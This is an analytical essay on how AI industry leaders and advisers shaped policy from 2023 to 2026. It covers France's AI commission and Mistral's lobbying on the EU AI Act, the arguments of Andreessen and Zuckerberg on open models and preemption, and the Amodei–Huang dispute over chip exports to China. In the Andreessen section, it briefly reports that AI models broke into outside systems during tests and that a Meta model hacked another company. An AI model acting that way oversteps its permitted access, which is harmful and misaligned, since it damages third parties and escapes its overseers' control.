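In September 2023, French Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a 15-member AI commission led by Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, and the economist Philippe Aghion. Its members included Arthur Mensch, who had co-founded the AI developer Mistral five months earlier, and Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022. O was by then an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. Yann LeCun of Meta and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind were also members, along with academics and a trade unionist.

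The commission gave President Emmanuel Macron 25 recommendations on 13 March 2024. It wanted the state to spend about €5 billion a year on AI for five years, and proposed a €10 billion fund, mostly private money, to finance AI companies and help other businesses adopt the technology. It called for more computing power in France and easier access to personal data, especially health records, with researchers needing advance permission in fewer cases. It also suggested a world AI organisation. Clifford later cited its estimate that France would need three times as many AI graduates within a decade.

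The commission recommended more money, computing power and data, all of which Mistral needed. Its American competitors Google and Meta needed them too but already had plenty, so a public fund for European developers would have helped Mistral more.

### Mistral and the EU AI Act

While the commission was at work, France was trying to weaken part of the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted and proposed codes of conduct instead, and talks nearly broke down. Under these codes, developers would have published a description of each model and its limits, with no penalties at first for violations.

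Mensch argued that the EU should regulate AI products rather than the underlying models. Under that approach, a company selling a medical chatbot would have to prove it safe, but the developer of the model inside it would not. The argument has some force, since the same model may be harmless in a game and dangerous in a hospital. But the company selling the chatbot may know little about how the model was trained, and a flaw in the model would affect every product built on it.

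Cédric O had already helped organise an open letter in June 2023, in which more than 150 European executives warned that the Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. That December, French media reported that his company had paid about €176 for Mistral shares that a new funding round had made worth some €23 million. Such a low price is usual for founders' shares, but the size of the holding gave a former minister a large personal stake in rules he was campaigning on. France's ethics authority had restricted his professional contacts with former government colleagues for three years after he left office, but the government itself had then appointed him to the commission.

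France's position seems to have changed between 2022 and 2023. In May 2022, when it chaired the negotiations among EU governments, it proposed a text that put duties on general-purpose AI. Mistral did not yet exist, so the timing fits the idea that having a national champion changed the government's mind. But the chair has to broker compromises, so the 2022 text may not have been what France itself wanted. ChatGPT's release in between also made the issue more important to everyone. Germany, which had its own AI developer in Aleph Alpha, sided with France, and American companies, including OpenAI, were also lobbying.

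Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept binding rules. All developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level that few models had reached at the time.

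France and Mistral still got some of what they wanted. Developers who release their models under free and open-source licences are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, and Mistral was then best known for its open models. The law also kept codes of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply. Days after the deal, Macron complained that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce. In February 2024, soon after EU governments approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a large model that it did not release openly. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because they had heard for months that looser rules would protect Europe's independence from American companies.

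### Advice the governments already wanted

France took its position on the AI Act four months before the French commission reported, so the dispute over the Act is not evidence that the commission influenced policy. The European Parliament adopted the Act on the day Macron received the report. Mensch and O may have influenced the government directly. Ministers may also have sympathised with them from the start, since O had led a public campaign against the draft Act three months before Borne appointed him.

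A government's promises from before it chose its adviser are better evidence of an adviser's influence. Labour's 2024 manifesto had already promised a National Data Library and fewer planning obstacles for data centres, so Clifford's recommendations on both mostly filled in the details. In June 2023, before his commission existed, Macron had promised €500 million for centres of AI research and training. When he announced money for such centres in May 2024, he was largely carrying out that plan.

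British ministers could answer 50 recommendations on publication day only because they had seen them beforehand, and they may have talked Clifford out of others that they disliked. The copyright consultation opened in December 2024, before the plan came out but after Clifford had spent months briefing ministers, so the dates do not show who influenced whom.

Recommendations that went against existing policy are a stronger test of Clifford's influence. In August 2024, while he was working on his review, the government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised: £500 million for the public AI computing network and £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Clifford then proposed expanding the network at least twentyfold and asked for a quick decision on large scientific computers. Ministers accepted the expansion in January 2025 and later found £750 million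 for Edinburgh. These reversals are the best evidence that he changed policy, although universities had also protested against the cuts, and ministers might have revived the projects anyway once they had the money.

The French commission asked for €5 billion a year, but the government never committed public money on that scale. It did adopt a cheaper proposal, for an international fund supporting AI in the public interest. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, France and its partners launched a foundation called Current AI with an initial $400 million. Its founder, Martin Tisné, had been a member of the commission.

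Governments did not always act on advice they wanted. Before it hired Clifford, Labour had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and he urged ministers to clarify quickly how they would regulate such models. Although he and the government agreed, MPs were still asking for the legal powers in November 2026. Clifford's drafts from the second half of 2024, and the department's comments on them, would be better evidence of his influence than the number of recommendations that ministers accepted.

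## Marc Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and the case against restricting AI

Marc Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg mainly want governments not to interfere with AI, whereas Matt Clifford and the French commission wanted governments to do more for it. Andreessen helped create an early web browser and later founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. He joined the board of Zuckerberg's company in 2008 and was still on it when he began writing about AI policy in 2023.

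### Andreessen's essays of 2023

Three weeks after Sam Altman asked the Senate to license AI developers, Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, called the public debate about AI a moral panic. He listed five common fears and rejected four. He argued that AI would not kill everyone, because it is code that people own and control and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. It would not cause mass unemployment, because cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things, which creates new jobs. He accepted only the fear that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. But he thought that existing laws covered the bad uses and that the police, armies and security teams should use AI too.

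The toaster comparison now looks weak, because a program doesn't have to be alive to do something its makers never intended. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that in 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests, and a Meta model hacked another company. Andreessen's point about defence has held up better. One victim of an OpenAI model was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Reuters, it had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

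Andreessen explained the campaign for AI regulation with the idea of Bootleggers and Baptists. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a "cartel" of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. He counted some paid safety researchers as bootleggers too. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, and gave the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. The biggest banks, he said, had since become "much, much larger".

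The banking example is weaker than it sounds. The assets of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, grew by about 70 per cent between 2008 and 2022, but the US economy grew by roughly as much before adjusting for inflation. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen questioned the motives of people paid to criticise AI but not his own, although he makes more money when AI succeeds. Andreessen did concede that attacking critics' motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer.

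Andreessen thought the greatest danger was that China would dominate AI. He wanted big companies, start-ups and open-source developers all to build as fast as they could, with no regulatory barriers to open source. Fortune reported his observation that conversations about AI policy in Washington go differently once China comes up (Mollman, 2023). He may believe the China argument himself, but he clearly also knew how well it worked on officials.

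That October, Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". He described a campaign against technology that went by names such as "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management", though he also counted monopolies and regulatory capture as enemies. He did not propose any particular law.

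Andreessen's argument about delay counts the harm from holding back a useful technology but leaves out the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Drug approval carries both risks. Patients die when a regulator takes an extra year to approve a life-saving medicine, but in the early 1960s a cautious American regulator also kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the US market.

### The Little Tech Agenda

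Andreessen and his partner Horowitz (2024) applied the argument to party politics in *The Little Tech Agenda*, published in July. They called bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups, which they named "Little Tech". They argued that big companies, which were once start-ups, now use regulation to "pull the rope ladder up behind them". They promised to support politicians who helped start-ups and oppose those who did not, whatever their party or their views on anything else.

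Their complaints covered much more than AI. They objected to investigations of blockchain companies, to a proposed tax on investment gains people had not yet cashed in, and to regulators who stopped big companies from buying start-ups. The last complaint is hard to reconcile with a campaign against incumbents. When Google buys a promising rival, it has one fewer competitor, but the rival's investors get paid. On both the tax and the takeovers, their positions match the interests of start-up investors more closely than those of start-ups that want to compete.

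A critic in Tech Policy Press argued that Andreessen and Horowitz were really fighting consumer protection, because enforcement could hurt the companies they had invested in. The critic went too far in saying they opposed a regulator that prevents "outright fraud". They complained of intimidation and "brute force" investigations, and did not ask Congress to legalise deception. But they never explained how a regulator should tell an innovative crypto company from a dishonest one without investigating it.

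The newsletter Disconnect dismissed the document's bipartisanship as a pretense. Eleven days after publishing it, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) announced their support for Donald Trump in *Trump Vs. Biden*. They warned that Biden's "administrative state" threatened to crush start-ups (Hetzner, 2024). Trump had already promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, so they did not give him that idea. They may simply have followed their own rule and picked the candidate who agreed with them.

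### Do big companies want the rules?

Some good evidence supports Andreessen's claim that regulation protects incumbents. His firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, who had worked at Meta for more than eight years, told Lawfare that a company with 200 lawyers can give one of them a new compliance form to fill in, while a company of five people may have to stop work. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found this kind of effect after the EU's privacy law came into force in 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent, and the market for those services had become 17 per cent more concentrated. Google and Facebook gained relative to smaller suppliers.

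But the effect depends on how legislators write the rule. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed the bill, though they should have liked it if they wanted rules to keep out small companies. Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. One of its objections was that developers afraid of being sued would stop releasing open models, which start-ups depend on. That concern is reasonable, but it is different from the claim that regulation would protect a cartel of big companies.

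The bootlegger theory better explains the proposals for licensing that Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith both made in May 2023. Licensing would have been harder on start-ups than on their own companies.

Small and big technology companies sometimes take the same side. In Microsoft's *AI for startups* (2024), Andreessen Horowitz and Microsoft jointly recommended "market-based approaches", including open-source AI. Andreessen's firm is itself large. It announced $15 billion in new funds in January 2026 and has invested in OpenAI as well as Mistral.

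### Zuckerberg's business reason for open models

Zuckerberg made a narrower case in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", which he published on 23 July 2024 with Llama 3.1, then Meta's largest open-weight model. He compared Llama with Linux, the free operating system that overtook closed competitors because anyone could improve it. He argued that developers could adapt an open model, run it cheaply and keep sensitive data on their own machines. On safety, he argued that many people could inspect an open model, and that governments and large institutions would always have more computing power than a criminal using the same model. He also thought that keeping models closed would not stop China from getting them, since a spy could steal one on a thumb drive.

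Zuckerberg was open about what Meta would gain. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* highlighted his resentment of Apple, whose rules limit what Meta's apps can do on an iPhone. He did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He also said that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta sold advertising rather than access to its models. Cheap AI could help it make better apps to put adverts in. OpenAI could not do the same because it sold its models.

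Meta's models were also less open than the term "open source" suggested. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, said in 2023 that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted its use. One restriction required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a licence, which affected only a few very large competitors.

### Meta's retreat and return

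Because Zuckerberg stated his business reason so clearly, it is possible to check what happened to his position when the business changed.

| Date | What Zuckerberg wrote | Meta's business | What Meta released |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Open source is "the path forward" | Sold advertising, not access to models | Llama 3.1, its best model, with open weights |
| July 2025 | Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source" | Llama 4 had disappointed; Meta was spending billions on a new laboratory | No new open flagship; work began on models it could keep closed |
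| August 2026 | Meta "will resume releasing some open source models" | Sold access to Muse Spark but trailed its closed rivals | Muse Glimmer, a small open model for personal computers |
| October 2026 | No new essay | Already had a newer version of Muse Spark | An open version of Muse Spark, with limits on commercial use |

Zuckerberg gave safety as his reason for the change in 2025, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read this as a sign that the company might open fewer models. Zuckerberg had already told an interviewer in April 2024 that Meta would not release a model if its abilities made that irresponsible. But Reuters attributes the change to Llama 4's poor reception, and Jewish World Review describes a new research team that gave priority to models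 Meta could keep to itself and charge for.

Meta's return to open models in 2026 also suggests that safety was not its main reason for closing them in 2025. If it had been, Meta should have been more reluctant to open the more capable models of 2026. Instead, Zuckerberg announced the return within days of a Meta model hacking another company. However, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports extra safety training and says that the model met the company's own thresholds for release, so Meta may have become better at reducing the risks.

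The commercial explanation is simpler. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta was trying to regain momentum, reassure investors and give itself "a political argument" for support. A company in third or fourth place loses less by giving a model away than the leader would, and it may win over developers who would otherwise build on a competitor's model.

Meta also held back its newest work. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether it would ever open the weights. Six weeks later, it still gave away a substantial model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. But Meta says only that the licence lets "many developers" use it for free. Zuckerberg has consistently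 believed that AI should reach as many people as possible, but how much of it he gives away has depended on Meta's position in the market.

### Balance of power

Zuckerberg gave his fullest argument in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He rejected the idea that developers could make one superintelligence safe for everybody, because no single system can serve people who want different things. He argued that safety would have to come from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he reasoned, they would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He made the same argument about hackers and businesses.

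The lawyer example works because a trial is symmetrical, with each side answering the other, but biological weapons may not be like that. A person with a superintelligent biologist might design a new disease in a week, while a million people with superintelligent biologists would still have to make, test and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg called for humility on this subject, tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. He also said Meta and others should adjust their strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples". A company could do that with a closed model by changing it or switching it off, but it cannot take back weights it has already released.

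Zuckerberg also fails to distinguish between open models, which people can download and control, and free assistants on Meta's servers, which give people access to AI but leave them dependent on Meta. Most of the essay is about the assistants. He promised a private mode in which even Meta could not see what people typed. Axios pointed out that the company's existing policies let it train on nearly every interaction with its AI service, although it had recently added an incognito mode.

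Some of Zuckerberg's proposals would require concessions from Meta. He offered to give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers to help it repair weak systems before release. He also gave Meta's board the power to approve safety criteria for releases, though he controls a majority of shareholder votes and so decides who sits on the board. Other proposals suited Meta well. He wanted data centres and power plants built faster, in a year when Reuters expected Meta to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure. He also warned that delaying American models by even a month could endanger the country's lead.

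He also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Companies that are behind benefit most from that principle. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models others want to copy, had lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation.

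People with no stake in Meta's success can share Zuckerberg's view of open source. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has tried to destroy Meta's business model, called his essay self-serving but agreed with him about open source. Its support doesn't settle the question of biological risk.

### Open-weight models in federal policy

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The department took public comments until March 2024 and reported on 30 July. It advised the government not to restrict such models for now, but to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. This fell short of Andreessen's demand for no barriers at all.

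Zuckerberg's essay had appeared a week earlier, almost certainly too late to affect the report, but Meta may have influenced it through the comments it submitted in the spring. Officials also had their own reasons for supporting open-weight models. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission and was responsible for much of the merger policy that Andreessen and Horowitz disliked, spoke in favour of them that July because she thought they helped small companies compete.

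The report also contradicts a later account from Andreessen's firm. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026) summarises Horowitz as saying that Biden's team "played Manhattan Project with closed models" while China took the lead in open ones. Biden's Commerce Department had advised against restricting open models. American companies closed their models mostly to sell access to them, and by 2026 Meta was one of those companies.

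The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, exactly a year after Zuckerberg's essay. The plan let developers choose between open and closed releases but said the government should encourage open models, partly because they could become a global standard. Zuckerberg had written that developers did not want to depend on a closed supplier, and that many organisations had sensitive data they could not send to one. The plan gave both reasons in similar words, applying the first to start-ups and the second to businesses and governments.

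These arguments were common among supporters of open models by then, so the match is only moderate evidence of his influence. The White House had also received more than 10,000 public comments, which researchers have since compared with the plan. DeepSeek's open model of January 2025 had given officials an obvious reason to want American alternatives. One week after the plan came out, Zuckerberg was backing away from the 2024 position the government had adopted, writing that Meta would have to be careful about opening its models.

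Zuckerberg's return to the subject had mixed results. He argued for openness in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026. In early August, before his long essay appeared, the administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters. The timing alone doesn't show that his op-ed influenced the decision. The administration was more restrictive on distillation. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) notes that it had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that used the technique on American models.

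### The fight over state laws

Preemption, a federal law or order that blocks state laws on the same subject, is the policy people most often associate with Andreessen's side of the argument. But Andreessen doesn't call for it in any of his three texts, and neither does Zuckerberg in his August essay. The idea may plausibly have come from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who in May 2024 proposed a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on new AI rules.

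In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Technology companies and investors lobbied for this moratorium. State attorneys general and child safety groups fought it, and Dario Amodei opposed it in an op-ed. Senators tried tying it to broadband grants and then shortening it to five years, but the compromise collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill.

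Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order said that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". The Little Tech Agenda makes the same argument, although opponents of state regulation had used it about other industries for decades. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so states could keep enforcing their laws unless a court or Congress stopped them.

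Two supporters of preemption made very different proposals in March 2026. The White House recommended that Congress override state laws that placed undue burdens on AI development, leave room for child protection, and create no new AI regulator. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose withdrawal had ended the five-year compromise, circulated a draft that would also have overridden some state laws, but would have given developers a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm and made online platforms easier to sue. The White House proposal matches Andreessen's position, but a company might well prefer the state laws to Blackburn's draft.

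By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted a general preemption law, and California's law on frontier models was still in force. Preemption had the support of the president and a large part of the industry, and Republicans had controlled Congress for two years, but its supporters could not agree with enough legislators on what should replace the state laws.

### Staff, advisers and Leading the Future

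Besides publishing, Andreessen's side had many ways to reach the government. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz until the end of 2024, became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI and worked on the Action Plan. Scott Kupor, the firm's first employee, took over the federal personnel office, which has much less to do with AI policy. Andreessen helped recruit people for the new administration. In March 2026 Trump appointed him and Zuckerberg to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. A photograph published with *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (Austin, 2026) shows Zuckerberg at the Capitol that same week, after a meeting in Senate Majority Leader John Thune's office.

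An official who repeats Andreessen's argument about start-ups may have read it in 2023 or heard it recently from Krishnan. Zuckerberg's August essay also followed an advertising campaign. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes a July video in which Meta says it is "betting on people".

The texts helped shape the firm's political work. In an article on its website, Andreessen Horowitz cites Andreessen's Bootleggers and Baptists argument and says that this problem is "exactly why" it built its policy and political programme. The largest product of that programme is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The firm launched it in August 2025 with other donors. Although the firm had promised to defend small companies from incumbents, those donors included Greg Brockman, the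 president of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies in the world. By the end of the year, the super PAC reported having raised $125 million.

Leading the Future wanted a single national policy on AI in place of state laws, and its affiliated non-profit announced a $10 million campaign for one in November 2025. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a crypto industry group that Andreessen Horowitz also funded and that spent heavily in the 2024 elections. Like Fairshake, it backed candidates from both parties, which fits the promise in the Little Tech Agenda better than the endorsement of Trump did. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

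Its early results were mixed. In the Illinois Democratic primaries of March 2026, it backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Both were well-known former members of Congress, and other groups were spending in the same races, so neither result is strong evidence of how much AI money can sway an election.

The group's first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models. The group's advertisements attacked him largely over his former job at Palantir and that company's work for the immigration agency ICE, although one of the group's donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir. Voters learned little about AI regulation from the advertisements, so their votes could not reveal much about their views on it. Other legislators may still have concluded that sponsoring an AI bill could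 bring a well-funded opponent. Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, a month after the group named Bores as its target, but only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

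## Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang on selling AI chips to China

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that the United States should let his company sell advanced AI chips to China, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that it should not. Both have a commercial interest in the decision, since Nvidia designs the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese AI developers who want to buy them. The government changed its policy several times between April 2025 and November 2026, so we can compare what each man had argued, and whom he had met, before each change.

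### What the controls cover

Export controls limit the sale of certain goods to certain countries. The United States first applied them to AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The tightened rules rate a chip mainly by its "total processing performance", which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A company needs a licence to sell China a chip that scores 4,800 or more.

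Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800. The company designed the H20 for China with a score of about 2,400, low enough that Nvidia could at first sell it there without a licence. The H20 was much worse than the H200 at training new models but good at running finished ones, which depends heavily on fast memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are more powerful than either.

### Amodei's argument

On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, the Wall Street Journal published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, an op-ed by Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They wanted strong export controls and more AI development at home. They called China's best chips, made by Huawei, "substantially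 less capable" than Nvidia's, although critics often say that China can use its own chips. They knew of no sizeable cluster of Huawei's AI chips outside China, and thought this meant China was struggling to meet its own needs.

Later that month, the success of R1, a cheap model from China's DeepSeek, sent Nvidia's shares down by about 17 per cent. Many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that they now mattered even more:

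1. More computing power makes better models. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent, and a $100 million model 60 per cent.
2. The cost of reaching a given level falls quickly, by his guess to about a quarter each year. Developers do not respond by buying fewer chips. They spend the savings on smarter models, which are worth far more.
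3. DeepSeek fitted this trend. A year of progress should make a model about four times cheaper to train. Amodei thought that V3, the model underneath R1, was also worse than the American models by another factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal.
4. AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would therefore still need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He expected it in 2026 or 2027.
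5. American companies would have those chips. If China had them too, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and overtake the United States. If it did not, America and its allies would lead for a time, and might keep the lead by using AI to build better AI.

Amodei did not think smuggling could close the gap. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips worth about $1 billion. He accepted that smugglers could hide $1 billion in trade, but not $10 billion or $100 billion. A million chips at the same price would cost $20 billion, which is above that limit. He also wanted the U.S. government to ban sales of the H20 chip to China.

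The fifth step is the weakest, since Amodei says only that a temporary lead might become a lasting one. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the choice more critically, as one between American and Chinese ownership of all-powerful AI.

### Huang's argument

Huang has made his case mostly in speeches, interviews and calls with investors. At the Computex trade show in Taipei in May 2025, he called the controls "a failure". He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers the energy and government support to develop faster.

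Huang's main argument is about software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and would have to rewrite and retest much of their work to switch to another company's chips. Huang estimates that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they have to use Huawei's chips, they will improve Huawei's software, and Huawei can then sell the chips and software together to other countries. Letting them buy from Nvidia will keep them improving an American product and help pay for Nvidia's research.

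Huang also told CNN in July 2025 that China's armed forces would not rely on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. In April 2026 he told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In December, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales* (2026), he warned that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. Amodei still opposed selling China powerful chips or the machines to make them.

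*Export Controls and Export Promotion*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues for promoting American AI abroad as a way to protect the United States. The US government could do that in India or Brazil while still refusing to sell Nvidia's best chips to China.

### Testing the two arguments

Much of the disagreement is about what limits Huawei's output. Suppose Chinese companies want a million AI chips this year and Huawei's factories can make only 200,000. If Nvidia sells them 500,000, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China has 700,000 chips instead of 200,000. Amodei's argument fits this situation. Huang's argument fits one in which Huawei could make the full million if it had the orders. Each chip Nvidia sells would then replace one that Huawei would have sold, and China would have a million chips either way.

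In the short run, the evidence favours Amodei. Jeffrey Kessler, the commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Analysts estimated that Nvidia had sold about a million H20s in China the year before. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. When Beijing decided in July 2026 to let companies buy some H200s, analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

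Huang's long-run prediction has also held up fairly well. By August 2026, Chinese chips dominated the Chinese market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). But China had been spending heavily on its own chip industry since 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips, and it kept restricting Nvidia's sales after Washington allowed them. The controls probably changed the thinking of Chinese companies more than that of their government. Before 2022, a company like Alibaba had little reason to accept a worse chip from a Chinese supplier.

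Both men could be right, because export controls can slow China for a few years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in ten. Whether to sell the chips then depends on whether the next few years matter more than the decade after them. Amodei thinks they do because he expects AI to become extremely powerful very soon.

The success of the Chinese model Kimi K3 is awkward for Amodei, who had called the controls the most important factor in whether China would keep up. He could reply that the controls had loopholes. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent banned chips in a Malaysian data centre, and his calculation about smuggling left out renting. That is reasonable, but if his supporters explain every Chinese success by a loophole, no result could count as evidence against the controls.

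Huang has a worse record on smuggling. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales". Both were real customs cases, but they involved at most a couple of hundred ordinary computer parts, which would not train a frontier model. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) notes that Huang had also said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That December, federal prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. By December 2026, when he testified under oath, Huang no longer denied that smuggling happened. He also told the committee that he was unfamiliar with the military uses of his chips, which weakens his earlier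 assurance about China's armed forces.

### What each company stood to gain

Nvidia has a financial interest in selling to China, which accounted for $17.1 billion, or 13 per cent, of its revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. After the US government restricted the H20 that April, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments and said it would lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Its revenue still grew by about 65 per cent that year because demand elsewhere was so strong. Huang put the Chinese market at $50 billion a year in 2025 and at about $100 billion in December 2026. Those figures are for what Chinese companies might spend, and Beijing would probably not let Nvidia have all of it.

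Anthropic gains less directly from limits on chip sales to China. Chinese developers release open-weight models that customers can run cheaply instead of paying for Claude, Anthropic's model. With fewer chips, those developers would find it harder to keep up. Anthropic also needs huge numbers of chips, so it benefits if suppliers sell more of them in the United States. It has long rented computing power from Amazon and Google, which have invested heavily in Anthropic and design chips that compete with Nvidia's.

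Amodei's position has also cost Anthropic money. In September 2025 the company stopped serving businesses under Chinese control, and it said this cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Two months later Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Although Amodei now had a large investor on the other side of the argument, in January 2026 he compared selling the chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In July 2023, well before Chinese models were serious competition, he had also asked senators to secure the AI supply chain.

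This is good evidence that Amodei believes what he says about chips, though not that he is right. Huang has been consistent too, but Nvidia has always wanted to sell in China, so his consistency is weak evidence of what he would say if it didn't.

### The decisions, April 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Decision | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | Anthropic asked for controls on the H20 in March; Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club |
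| May 2025 | The Commerce Department drops a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries | Nvidia had opposed the rule; Anthropic had supported it and wanted parts of it tightened |
| July 2025 | Officials promise licences for the H20 | Huang met Trump four days earlier |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to pay the government 15 per cent of revenue from these sales | Huang met Trump again |
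| Autumn 2025 | Trump decides not to offer China Blackwell chips | Huang wanted to sell them; senior advisers objected |
| December 2025 | Trump allows the H200 for vetted buyers, with a 25 per cent cut; Congress leaves chip limits out of the 2026 defence act | Huang met Trump and Republican senators |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department issues rules for reviewing H200 licences | China's customs officers were turning H200s away |
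| July–August 2026 | Beijing allows limited purchases of the H200 | Chinese developers were short of chips for training |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts rented chips; Nvidia stops H200 sales to China | Huang resigned on 12 November |

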